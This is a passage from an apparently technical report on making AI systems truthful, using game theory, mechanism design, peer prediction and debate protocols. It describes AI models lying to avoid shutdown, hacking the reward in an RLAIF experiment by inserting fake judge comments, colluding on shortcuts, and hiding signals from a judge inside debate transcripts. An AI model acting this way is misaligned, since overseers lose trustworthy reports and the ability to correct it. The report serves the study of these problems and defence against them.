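The manager would himself be better off if he could commit to reporting m exactly, but he can't make a binding promise not to exaggerate. He loses 0.041 on average at the better equilibrium, because shareholders who know only the interval often invest an amount far from what he wants. If they knew m, he would lose only 0.01.

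Neither of his two messages is ever false, but his policy is not truthful under Definition 7, because informed shareholders would always invest exactly m. In this model no truthful equilibrium exists for any bias above zero, however small. This is partly because m can take any value, so that the manager can always exaggerate by just the amount he wants. If m could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, a bias of 0.1 would do no harm. Claiming 0.5 when the truth was 0 would bring him an investment 0.4 above his target, whereas the truth would leave him only 0.1 below it. He can be honest as long as his bias is no more than half the gap between neighbouring values. A conflict of interest is therefore easier to tolerate when the receiver asks a coarse question. (A language model that reports its confidence to a user who may delegate a task to it also sends a message that costs it nothing.)

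Babbling is always an equilibrium of a cheap-talk game, since a receiver who ignores every message gives the sender no reason to make them informative. Slightly lowering the sender's payoff for misreporting may help. In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, Kartik (2003) adds a second channel in which misreporting lowers the sender's payoff. Using a refinement that restricts how receivers interpret unexpected messages, he finds that a small loss of this kind rules out babbling unless it is the only cheap-talk equilibrium. With a bias of 0.1, babbling would be ruled out, but the shareholders would still not learn the exact figure.

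Consulting several senders may seem a better solution. If two managers both know m, the shareholders can compare their reports and threaten an investment that both would dislike if the reports differ. But honest managers might also differ slightly because they observed m imperfectly. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, requires equilibria to be robust to a broad class of beliefs about such errors, and finds that the senders again reveal only intervals. Receivers do best to consult senders whose biases are small and point in opposite directions. (Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge, also relies on more than one sender.)

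### When claims can be proved

The result changes if the sender can prove what it says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* credits Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) with this approach, in which agents can withhold information but not lie.

Suppose a manager wants as much investment as possible and can either prove the exact value of m or stay silent. Shareholders invest whatever they expect m to be. If every manager stayed silent, shareholders would invest 0.5, so managers with m above 0.5 would do better by proving it. The average m among silent managers would then be 0.25, so those above 0.25 would prove theirs too. The average would fall to 0.125, and so on. In the only equilibrium, shareholders assume that a silent manager has the lowest possible m, and every manager with a higher m proves it.

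The manager with a bias of 0.1 would also disclose everything. If his figure were above what shareholders invest after silence, staying silent would leave investment further below his target than proving his figure would. In any group of silent managers with different figures, some have figures above the group's average, and they would disclose instead. A truthful equilibrium therefore exists at any positive bias when managers can prove their figures, whereas none exists when they can only use cheap talk.

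This argument depends on several assumptions besides the impossibility of lying, and each can fail:

- *The receiver knows that the sender has the evidence.* Suppose only 90% of managers can prove their figures, and whether they can is unrelated to the figure itself. Silence is then sometimes innocent. Managers who have proof withhold it if m is below about 0.24. If only half have proof, they withhold it below about 0.41.
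- *Proof is free.* If it costs the manager 0.1, he stays silent whenever m is below 0.2.
- *The receiver is sceptical.* If shareholders treat a silent manager as average, every manager below 0.5 stays silent.
- *The receiver knows what the sender wants.* If some managers want high investment and others want low investment, silence could hide either a low figure or a high one.

In the shutdown game, even if every AI wanted to stay on, an aligned AI that could prove its alignment would do so, and the human would shut down the rest. But suppose that only 80% of aligned AIs had such proof. Five-sixths of the AIs that offered no proof would then be unaligned, so the human would shut them all down, including the aligned ones, and earn 0.8. The policy would fail the truthfulness test even though no AI withheld proof that would have helped it.

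### Reports to a mechanism

So far the receiver has been free to respond as she likes. *Mechanism design* is the branch of economics that studies what a designer could achieve by committing to rules before the agents send any messages. A *mechanism* consists of the messages each agent can send and a rule that turns the messages sent into an outcome. In a *direct* mechanism, each agent reports its private information, which economists call its type.

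According to the *revelation principle*, any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism is also the outcome of a direct mechanism in which truthful reporting is an equilibrium. The proof is short:

1. Take any mechanism and one of its equilibria. The equilibrium specifies what each type of each agent does.
2. Build a direct mechanism that asks the agents for their types, works out what those types would have done at the equilibrium, and applies the old rule to those messages. If everybody reports truthfully, the outcome is the same as before.
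3. Suppose an agent considers reporting a false type while the others report truthfully. It would get what it could have got in the old mechanism by behaving like that type. The old behaviour was an equilibrium, so this can't be an improvement.

The revelation principle lets us find the best mechanism without examining every possible one. Suppose the human in the shutdown game has no checks, penalties or charges, but can commit to any rules about which AIs help and which stay on, including rules with several rounds of questions or random decisions. To find the best rules, we need only consider those under which the AI reports its type truthfully.

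Write h_A and s_A for the average values of D_S and D_T under the rules for an AI that reports being aligned, and h_U and s_U for one that reports being unaligned. An unaligned AI reports truthfully only if

-h_U + 10 × s_U ≥ -h_A + 10 × s_A,

which means that 10 × (s_A - s_U) can't exceed h_A - h_U. Since D_S lies between -1 and 1, h_A - h_U is at most 2, so s_A - s_U is at most 0.2. The human's average payoff is half of s_A - s_U and therefore at most 0.1.

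She can achieve this by promising to leave every helpful AI running and to shut down only 10% of the unhelpful ones. An unaligned AI then earns 9 whether it helps or refuses, so it has no reason to pretend. An aligned AI earns 11 by helping and 7 by refusing. The human earns 0.1, slightly more than the 0 she gets without commitment.

This example also shows why the designer has to be able to commit to the rules. Once an AI refuses to help, the human knows that it is unaligned and wants to shut it down, but the rules require her to leave it running in 90% of cases. If she broke them, she would be back in the original game, where honesty isn't an equilibrium policy.

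The revelation principle applies to reports made to a mechanism, not to a receiver who can use them however she wants. For the equilibrium in which every AI helps and stays on, the direct mechanism asks each AI for its type, then has it help and leaves it running whatever it reported. Truthful reporting is an equilibrium only because the report doesn't affect what happens to the AI. If the human could read the reports and act on them, the unaligned AIs would lie. The principle therefore doesn't imply that someone can always get an honest answer from an AI by asking the right question.

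### Making truth the only equilibrium

Even with commitment, the revelation principle guarantees only that truthful reporting is *an* equilibrium of the direct mechanism. The mechanism may also have other equilibria in which the agents lie.

Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proves that a designer can always restrict herself to truthful direct mechanisms without losing anything only if she judges each mechanism by its best equilibrium. If she gives any weight to the possibility of a worse one, in some situations she does strictly better with an indirect mechanism.

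Whitmeyer's proof uses a game in which two agents, each with two equally likely types, want to use the same reporting rule. Each gets 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and -1 if only one lies. Both telling the truth and both lying are therefore equilibria. He then adds a third message, C, which doesn't correspond to either type. Here are one agent's payoffs.

| Agent's own message | Other tells the truth | Other lies | Other sends C |
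|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | -1 | 0 |
| Lie | -1 | 0 | -1 |
| C | -0.5 | 1 | -0.5 |

C is better than lying whatever the other agent does, so neither agent will lie. Once lying is ruled out, telling the truth is better than C whatever the other agent does. Truth-telling is therefore the only equilibrium, and nobody sends C. A direct mechanism doesn't allow this extra message, and Whitmeyer shows that no direct mechanism can achieve the designer's best outcome here without also allowing the worse one.

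The situation is better if the designer can use money. Whitmeyer proves that she can then come as close as she likes to any equilibrium payoff of any mechanism with a direct mechanism whose *only* equilibrium is truthful. The result requires several assumptions:

- The designer can commit to the rules and to payments of any size.
- Each agent's payoff is its value for the outcome minus what it pays.
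- Agents have *private values*, so each cares about its own type and the outcome, but not about the others' types.
- The agents' types are independent of one another, and each agent has finitely many possible types.
- The designer and the agents know how likely each type is, and every type is possible.
- Different types of the same agent differ in how they compare the outcomes.

The designer starts with payments that make each agent strictly prefer the truth when the others are truthful, and then adds bets between the agents on what they will report. Suppose two agents each have two equally likely types. One agent wins if their reports match, and the other wins if they differ. If both are truthful, each report is like a fair coin toss to the other agent, so the bets are worth nothing on average and don't affect the incentive to be truthful. But if one agent favoured a particular report, the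 other could exploit this. With large enough stakes, the agents have to make each report almost exactly as often as truthful agents would.

This alone doesn't rule out lying, because two agents who always lie also make each report half the time. The other assumptions rule it out. An agent with private values cares only about what the others report, not whether those reports are true. If types are independent and the others' reports have the same frequencies as truthful ones, the agent is in the same position as if the others were truthful, where it strictly prefers to tell the truth.

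When only one agent has private information, the bets are unnecessary. A strict preference for the truth already makes truth-telling the only equilibrium, because that agent has nobody else to coordinate with. If the human in the shutdown game committed to copying the AI's move, a penalty with qF above 18 would make honest play the AI's only best response. The extra equilibrium in the table of remedies exists because the human there doesn't have to copy the AI.

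The result is hard to use outside theory. The proof shows that a large enough bet exists but doesn't give its size, and an AI system may not value payments in the required way. It also matters whether the designer knows how likely each combination of types is. Whitmeyer shows that if she doesn't, and at least two agents have private information, the revelation principle can fail even if she assumes the agents will play the best equilibrium. He assumes that the agents know these odds but report only their types. If they can report the odds too, the principle holds again. Finally, even a unique equilibrium doesn't by itself ensure that agents who learn by trial and error will reach it.

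### When nobody can check the fact

Independence excludes cases where several agents observe the same fact, such as two inspectors who examine one machine. *Peer prediction* uses the correlation between such agents' observations. It is meant for facts that nobody can check, so the designer can only compare the agents' reports and reward agreement.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with two agents who each observe a signal of 1 or 2. Both see 1 with probability 0.4, both see 2 with probability 0.3, and they see different signals with probability 0.3. Suppose each is paid 1 when their reports agree. When an agent sees 1, the probability that the other also saw 1 is 0.4/0.55, or about 0.73. When an agent sees 2, the probability that the other also saw 2 is 0.3/0.45, or about 0.67. If the other agent is truthful, the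 truth is therefore the best report, so truth-telling is an equilibrium.

But truth-telling pays only 0.7 on average, whereas two agents who always report 1 are paid 1 every time and don't have to look. Equilibria like this, in which the reports don't depend on what the agents observed, are called *uninformative*. Better payments can't solve the problem when there are two agents, two signals and a single task. Shnayder and his co-authors cite a proof by Jurca and Faltings (2005) that, in this setting, any such scheme that makes truth-telling an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more.

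Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) avoided this problem by giving the agents several tasks. An agent gains 1 if its report on a shared task agrees with the other's, and loses 1 if its report on a second task agrees with the other's report on a third. The agents don't know in advance which task counts for the reward. The penalty cancels, on average, the reward for agreeing by chance. With the signals above, truthful reports on unrelated tasks agree with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505.

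| Both agents' policy | Payment for agreement alone | Payment with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Report the truth | 0.7 | 0.7 - 0.505 = 0.195 |
| Always report 1 | 1 | 1 - 1 = 0 |
| Report the opposite signal | 0.7 | 0.195 |

Truth-telling now has a higher payoff than any other policy except the inverted policy, which swaps the labels and has the same payoff. Neither agreement between reports nor Definition 7 can distinguish the inverted policy from honesty.

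This scheme doesn't always work when there are more than two signals, because observing one signal may make a different signal more likely for the other agent, as with neighbouring grades for the same essay. Shnayder and colleagues therefore reward pairs of reports that occur together more often than they would by chance, even if the reports aren't identical. Their mechanism is *informed truthful*, which means that no combination of policies pays more than truth, and truth pays strictly more than reporting without looking at the task. It works with as few as two agents and three tasks. The designer has to know which pairs of signals are positively correlated, or estimate this from a large number of tasks.

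All these schemes assume that agents care about their reports only because of the payments. Shnayder and his co-authors exclude, for example, a diner who misreports a restaurant's quality to bring it more business. An AI that reports on its own alignment and wants to stay on would be excluded for the same reason, unless the payments outweighed what it gained by lying.

The guarantees cover only policies based on the signals in the model, but agents may be able to coordinate on something else, an objection from Gao and colleagues (2016) that Shnayder and his co-authors discuss. Suppose two graders ignore the quality of essays and report only whether each is longer than average. If half of the essays are, the graders' reports always match on the same essay and match half the time on different essays. Each grader earns the difference, 1 - 0.5 = 0.5, compared with 0.195 for telling the truth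 in the example above. AI systems with similar training might share such a shortcut without planning to collude. Gao and colleagues suggest checking a random fraction of reports against the facts, which requires somebody who can establish the facts in at least some cases.

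## Training systems towards truthful equilibria

The remedies in the previous section change a game's payoffs or what the receiver can find out. A developer who trains the sender can also change how it learns, by rewarding it for something other than its real payoff, ruling out some policies, or training a second AI system to oppose it.

### Cutting off influence and filtering policies

Sahbane and colleagues tested two early methods on the war game and the game in which the receiver bets on a number. They trained the sender by trial and error against a receiver with a fixed policy.

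*Path-specific objectives* stop the sender from learning to influence the receiver. The developer deletes the information link from the sender's action to the receiver's decision and gives the receiver some fixed behaviour. The sender trains in this altered game and then plays the real one. In the altered war game, the defender can't deter an attack by looking strong. Its action affects only whether it earns the payoff of 1 for acting as its type prefers, so it learns to play honestly.

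*Shielding* leaves the game as it is and filters the policies:

1. Start from a reference policy that the developer knows is not deceptive.
2. Look for a candidate policy that earns the sender more.
3. Go through every possible setting of the chance variables and check whether the candidate intentionally deceives the receiver in any of them.
4. If it does, reject it. If not, make it the new reference policy and return to step 2.

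In the war game, a defender earns slightly more by always defending than by playing honestly, but the check rejects this policy because a weak defender deceives the attacker by defending.

| Training method | War game | Betting game |
|---|---|---|
| Neither method | Always defends (deceptive) | Names the wrong number when that pays (deceptive) |
| Path-specific objectives | Honest play | Learns nothing |
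| Shielding | Honest play | Honest play |

In the betting game, the sender earns a reward only through the receiver's bet. Training with path-specific objectives deletes the link between the bet and the reward, so nothing the sender does affects its payoff and it has nothing to learn from. This removes the incentive to inform the receiver as well as the incentive to mislead it, whereas shielding removes only the deceptive policies.

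Neither method makes honesty an equilibrium of the real game. The defender could still gain 0.1 by always defending, so if it kept learning from its real payoff after training, it would return to deception. In the shutdown game, deleting the link makes the AI's payoff V × D_S plus a constant, and the AI learns to play honestly no matter how much it values staying on. But in the real game, against a human who copies its move, it would still do better by always helping.

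Both methods can also miss deception that is a side effect. In SmartVault, the human's guess doesn't affect the AI's payoff, so deleting the link would change nothing. The shield would allow the AI's policy because it only rejects intentional deception. A shield that used the truthfulness test instead would reject the policy.

Sahbane and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept. Their games have one time step, the receiver never adapts, and the optimal policies are easy to find without any training. Shielding also needs a safe policy to start from, and the researchers don't know whether the method would reliably find good policies. The exhaustive check is the hardest part to scale up, since nobody can list every situation a language model might encounter.

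### Debate and obfuscated arguments

In *debate*, two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, and the judge's verdict determines their rewards. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise systems whose work is too complex for people to check in full.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that writes a large piece of software. A second AI claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first defends the function by citing a library's documentation, and the second replies that a different version of the library is installed. A human can settle the dispute by checking the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

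Each debater wants to win regardless of the truth. As the previous section explained, a single sender with such preferences can't convey anything through cheap talk. Debate can be more informative because the judge checks one claim at the end, and each debater has a reason to steer the argument towards one of the other's claims that will fail the check.

In the original version, the first debater, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims. The second, Bob, picks one that he thinks is false. Alice then splits that one, and so on until the judge can decide. This works only if Bob can find a false subclaim. Barnes (2020) described how Alice can stop him from finding one with an *obfuscated argument*, which has a flaw that neither debater can locate.

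Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly check that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice divides the numbers up to its square root into 100 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these subclaims is false. If Bob has no idea which, he picks a true one 99% of the time and loses, even though he knows that Alice is wrong.

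A 2024 protocol called *doubly-efficient debate* avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a human could judge. This gives up the main advantage of splitting claims, which is that most of the argument never has to be written down.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published their own solution in 2025. Bob now only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, instead of finding the flaw, and Alice chooses which subclaim to pursue.

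1. Alice answers the question yes or no. Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random, using Bob's probabilities. A rule agreed in advance turns it into an answer to the current claim, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. If this is above Bob's earlier probability and Alice said "too low", or below it and she said "too high", she gains the difference and Bob loses it. If she named the wrong direction, she pays him the difference.
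5. Alice chooses one of the subclaims, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. At the last level, a human judges the remaining claim, and this judgement replaces the random draw.

Alice also receives a starting reward proportional to the probability Bob assigned to her answer. The stakes grow at each level by a factor ρ chosen in advance. With d levels of splitting, the starting reward is at most 1/ρ^(d+1), and the last level, where the human decides, has a weight of 1.

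In the prime number example, suppose there is only one level of splitting and the human can judge any one range. Bob gives "the number is prime" a probability of 0. He says that exactly one range contains a factor and that it is equally likely to be any of the 100, so each of Alice's subclaims has a probability of 0.99. Every combination drawn from his probabilities contains one false subclaim, which makes the answer "not prime". This matches his earlier 0, so Alice gains nothing from this step.

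She must then choose a range. If she says that 0.99 is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, which averages to 0. If she says it is too high, the signs reverse and the average is again 0. She gets no starting reward either, because Bob gave her answer a probability of 0. She would have received the full starting reward by answering "not prime". The obfuscated argument earns her nothing because she knows no more than Bob does about where the flaw is.

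The general proof uses the same idea. Whatever policy Alice uses, some Bob with only moderately more computation can give probabilities that she can't distinguish from the truth. Her average payoff is then at most her share of correct answers divided by ρ^(d+1), plus a small error. The proof constructs this Bob with a learning procedure that would need to know the correct answers, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but not how to train one. His computation also grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. With q = 10, 2^(3q) is about a billion.

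### Why sound arguments can lose

An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is *stable*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a split ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with a probability of at most ε, the combined answer is wrong with a probability of at most ρε. (The 2025 version defined stability differently, which led to an error in the main theorem. They corrected this in July 2026.)

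Suppose Alice claims that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, Bob would have to reject a quarter of the supporting studies. If he spreads his doubt evenly, he must give each supporting study a 25% chance of being wrong, so the split is 4-stable. A proof with 100 steps, all of which must be correct, is much less stable. Bob can deny its conclusion by giving each step only a 1% chance of being wrong.

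Suppose ρ is 4, there is one level of splitting, and Alice is right. If Bob is honest, she gets only the starting reward of 1/16. If he gives her answer a probability of 0 and spreads his doubt evenly, she loses the starting reward but catches him at the last level.

| Alice's argument | Her payoff if Bob is honest | Her payoff if Bob denies the true claim |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of studies agree | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
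| All 100 steps are correct | 0.0625 | 0.01 |

Bob's payoff is the negative of Alice's, so he loses by lying about the studies but gains by lying about the proof. For the proof, he gives the same probabilities that he used to defeat the false claim about the prime number. The protocol can't distinguish a correct but fragile argument from an obfuscated one, so it rejects both. Rejecting a correct argument is the safer error, but some true answers will lose even when both debaters know they are true.

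Setting ρ to 100 would let Alice win with the proof. But her reward for a correct answer would then be only 1/10,000, even with one level of splitting. In general, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows in proportion to ρ^d.

### Three strengths of guarantee

A protocol can guarantee that honesty is an equilibrium policy, that every equilibrium is honest, or that honesty is a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is best whatever the other agent does. Consider a simple game under three alternative sets of rules, in which Alice answers honestly or lies, and Bob checks her answer or skips the check. Each cell gives Alice's payoff and then Bob's.

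| What they do | Rules A | Rules B | Rules C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest, Bob checks | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Alice lies, Bob checks | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Alice is honest, Bob skips | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Alice lies, Bob skips | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Under rules A, it is an equilibrium for Alice to be honest and Bob to check, but it is also an equilibrium for Alice to lie and Bob not to check. Under rules B, Bob always does better by checking, so Alice is honest in the only equilibrium, though she would still lie if she expected him not to check. Under rules C, she earns more by being honest whether or not he checks.

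The difference matters for agents that are still learning. Under both A and B, if Bob starts by checking 20% of the time, Alice earns 0.8 by lying and 0.2 by being honest. Under A, Bob then learns from her lies to stop checking. Under B, he learns to check more, and she has a reason to become honest once he checks more than half the time. Under C, being honest earns her more from the start.

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate is closest to rules B. It applies to *Stackelberg equilibria*, in which one agent, here Alice, commits to a policy and the other then responds as well as it can. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in every such equilibrium, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, where ε is a small error that depends on how well the assumptions hold. The result requires that, on all but a very small fraction of questions, she can answer every subclaim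 that comes up and her argument is stable. It is an average over questions and doesn't guarantee the right verdict on any particular one.

### A protocol in which honesty is dominant

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, claim the strongest guarantee, that honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters on every individual question. All four authors also worked on the revised version of prover-estimator debate, and the new protocol handles the same class of problems with simpler rules:

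1. Alice splits her claim and gives an answer to each subclaim. These answers must add up to what she claimed before, or she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. The measure, *fractional block sensitivity*, turns out to be equivalent to stability. If it is above ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation. They repeat the process for that subclaim.
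4. At the last level, a human checks Alice's answer. She wins if it is correct.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that most studies support a drug and says that two-thirds of them do. She must have misreported at least a quarter of the studies she counts as supporting, so Bob can pick one of these at random, without knowing which are false, and catch a lie at least a quarter of the time. If she claimed instead that 50 out of 99 studies supported the drug, one error would be enough to overturn the result. The sensitivity would be 50, and she would lose immediately. She would also lose immediately in the example where she needed all 100 of her ranges to contain no factor.

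If Alice's original answer is wrong, her chance of losing a debate with d levels is at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this minimum is 1/64. At that rate, Bob has about a 99% chance of catching her at least once if he repeats the debate 300 times. If each split had 99 parts, checking everything would mean judging 99³ claims, almost a million.

Honesty is dominant for Alice because it wins every debate if the assumptions hold. It isn't strictly better against every opponent, since a lying Alice would also beat a Bob who never picked a false subclaim. The claim holds more loosely for Bob, because if Alice always put her lie in the first subclaim, he would do better by always choosing that one than by picking at random. But in this example, picking at random guarantees him at least a 1/64 chance of winning against any lie, and near certainty over enough repetitions, so he has little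 to gain from guessing where she hides it.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol could do much better if its only access to human judgement is through questions and answers. It would need at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d questions to reach the right verdict with a probability of at least 1 − ε. With ρ = 4, three levels and a 10% chance of error, that is at least 52 questions.

Both protocols assume that Alice can find a stable argument and answer every part of it, and that the human judges the final claim correctly. If the human misjudged even 1% of final claims at random, an honest Alice would lose at least one of the 300 debates about 95% of the time. The judge would then have to tell an honest Alice, who would lose 1% of debates, from a lying one, who would lose at least 2.5%. Systematic errors would be worse, because Alice could steer the debate towards claims that people tend to get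 wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this among the problems they have not solved.

### Winning honestly while revealing something else

Even when the verdict is correct, Alice has some freedom in how she argues for it. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, argue that she can use this freedom to pursue another goal. For example, if she has to show that a bridge is unsafe, she could choose evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage, although nobody asked about the cause.

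Their formal result concerns doubly-efficient debate about a computation with random steps. At each step, Alice reports the probability that the next bit is 1. Bob may stop the debate to dispute her figure, which the judge then checks by sampling. Because both the judge's check and Bob's own estimates must allow for sampling error, Alice can add a small shift Δ to each report if a hidden fact is true and subtract it if the fact is false.

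If the shift Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is now a constant that measures the precision the protocol requires, her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what the computation would give. But the information in the transcript about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until the transcript reveals a substantial part of the fact. This may take a very long debate, because the protocol sets d to at least 150. The shift must therefore be below 1/2,400, and Δ² times the number of steps reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps.

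They propose letting Bob also dispute Alice's average error over the last W steps. Random errors tend to cancel out in this average, so it exposes constant shifts of about 1/(d√W) or more. An honest Alice still wins at least 60% of the debates in which she is right, while one who uses such a shift wins less than 1%. The judge has to do more work, and the remedy only stops Alice from passing on information through a constant shift. She could vary the direction of the shift according to a prearranged pattern to keep her average error near zero.

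By this report's standards, such an Alice isn't necessarily deceptive. The judge reaches the right verdict, and Holland and colleagues measure how much the transcript reveals, not whether anyone comes to believe something false. Knowing more can't leave a judge who responds optimally worse off on average. The danger is greater if the judge takes a slanted choice of evidence at face value, or if the transcript reaches another AI system that can read the hidden signal. The theorems about debate concern only whether the answer is correct, so Holland and colleagues' argument doesn't refute them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had themselves noted that debaters might hide information in their subclaims.

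### Whether learners reach the equilibrium

An equilibrium guarantee is of little use if training doesn't lead to an equilibrium. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) studies whether it does under the peer-prediction scheme that rewards agreement on a shared task and penalises agreement on unrelated ones.

They began with a standard condition on learning algorithms called *no regret*. An algorithm meets this condition if, in the long run, it earns on average at least as much as the best fixed policy would have earned against the same reports from the other agent. They proved that, under any scheme whose payments depend on a limited number of recent reports, two agents can have no regret and still never settle on the truth. In their counterexample, the agents follow a sequence of reports unrelated to what they observe.

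They then considered agents that choose among four policies: reporting the truth, reporting the opposite, always reporting 1 and always reporting 0. Each agent keeps a running total of what each policy would have earned so far and favours the one with the highest total.

- The totals for the two constant policies never go above 1 or below -1. An agent that always reports 1 gains when the other reports 1 on the current task and loses when the other reported 1 on the previous task, so the gains and losses cancel.
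- The totals for the truth and its opposite always add up to zero, so one of them is at least 0.
- If the other agent is mostly truthful, the total for the truth tends to rise, which makes both agents more likely to be truthful.

With the signals in the previous section's example, the truthful policy gains 0.195 per task on average when the other agent is truthful. After 100 tasks its total would be about 19.5, compared with -19.5 for the opposite policy and at most 1 for the constant policies. If one agent favours the truthful policy and the other favours its opposite, both lose, and eventually one of them switches.

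Feng and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, both agents end up always reporting the truth or always reporting the opposite. Their current version requires an agent's chance of trying other policies to fall quickly enough as its preferred policy's lead over them grows. They added this condition after another researcher found a problem with the original theorem. Without the condition, the chance still goes to zero, but the agent might keep trying other policies occasionally for ever.

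This result is encouraging because the agents avoid the uninformative equilibria without anyone coordinating them. But a designer still needs outside information to tell whether they have learned to report the truth or its opposite. The proof covers only pairs of agents with two possible signals, who know what each of four policies would have earned. The simulations add little support, as the researchers acknowledge. A mistake in the code produced signals that violated the theorem's assumptions, and the measure of convergence also counted agents that settled on an uninformative report.

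No comparable theorem shows that language models trained by debate will reach the equilibria described above. For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that his policy stays close to a best response to hers. They also suggest monitoring her average payoff. If it falls below a known threshold, she is not giving correct answers backed by stable arguments. This check is reliable only if Bob is well trained, because Alice could earn a high payoff with wrong answers against a poorly trained Bob.

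### Experiments with trained debaters

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first evidence that training models to win debates makes judges more accurate. An attempt in 2023 had found no significant improvement. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) used debates as extra context when training a weak model. The debates helped the weak model extract reliable information from a stronger, untrusted model.

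The most direct test of debate as a training method is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. *Reward hacking* means getting a high reward without doing the task properly. Alice proposes a solution to a maths problem and Bob criticises it. The judge, a language model, reads the debate and decides whether the solution is correct, and this decision is the reward. In the baseline, the judge sees only Alice's solution. According to the accompanying post, only Alice's first answer is kept when the system is deployed, so Bob's only purpose is to improve the rewards.

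In the baseline, Alice learned to manipulate the judge. She inserted fake comments from the judge or Bob, adopted an authoritative tone and declared problems flawed. With debate, her accuracy on problems outside the training set stayed at its peak as training continued, instead of declining. She took longer to reach that peak, but the researchers had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable with two players, and only half of each batch was used to improve her solutions.

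This is evidence that an opponent can make a judge harder to fool, but not that the debaters reached an equilibrium. The researchers note that the win rate can stay steady while both players keep adapting to each other. The experiment also used the judge's verdict on the whole debate, without the subclaims and probability estimates that the prover-estimator theorems rely on. The result doesn't always hold. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Wells and colleagues (2026) also raised accuracy in mathematics by training debaters with a weaker judge, but their debaters still learned to exploit the judge.

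Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a debate between a proposer and a critic gives more accurate reward labels for programming and logic problems when the judge can see all the information. Debate helped only when the critic was better at recognising correct answers than the judge was alone. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening position, and the rebuttals made the verdict neither better nor worse. In these settings, the critic served mainly as a second, more capable assessor, whereas the theoretical protocols rely on gradually narrowing a dispute until a weak judge can settle it.

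The choice of judge also matters. The finding in the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* comes from an experiment in which each human participant judged a single debate. If the finding generalizes, experiments with weak AI judges may underestimate how much debate would help human judges. But training needs far more verdicts than people can give, so developers would still have to find an AI judge that benefits from debate as people do.

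## Testing trained models for truthfulness

The guarantees for debate hold only at an equilibrium, and nobody has shown that training brings language models to one. A developer therefore has to test the policy that a trained model has learned. One test, based on the definition of truthfulness, is to record enough of the model's behaviour to estimate its policy and then work out how well a receiver who knew that policy could do.

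### From the definition to a measurement

1. Choose a fact V and a decision that depends on it. Establish that the model knows V, either by telling it or by asking it a neutral question.
2. Give the model a reason to mislead. Run the same cases without that reason as a control.
3. Run many trials with each value of V and record what the model does.
4. Fit a best-responding receiver to these records, using Bayes' rule as before.
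5. Compare her decisions and her payoff with those of a receiver who sees V.

A model can fail the truthfulness test through ignorance, so the definition doesn't require checking what the model knows. Without that check, though, a tester can't tell a model that misleads from one that is mistaken.

The trials have to cover every value of the fact. If you tested only aligned AIs in the shutdown game, an AI that always helps would look perfect. Suppose you run 100 trials with an aligned AI, which helps in 98 of them, and 100 with an unaligned AI, which helps in 30. A human who responds as well as possible then earns 0.98 - 0.30 = 0.68, while a human who knows whether the AI is aligned earns 1.

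The receiver is harder to fit when messages are free text, because every message may be different. A receiver fitted to all the trials could memorise which fact went with which message, so the tester should fit her on some trials and score her on others. On new trials, a fitted receiver can't earn more on average than the true best response, so a poor fit makes the policy look less truthful than it is.

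To catch a model that always says the opposite of the truth, the tester should also score a receiver who takes messages at face value. Abdulhai and colleagues score only this kind of receiver, so their measure can't show whether a listener who knew the speaker's habits would have been misled.

### How many trials a test needs

Suppose a model fails to play honestly with probability p in each trial, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 - p)^n. With p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is about 5%. So if 3,000 trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general, the 95% bound after n trials with no failures is roughly 3/n.

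| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
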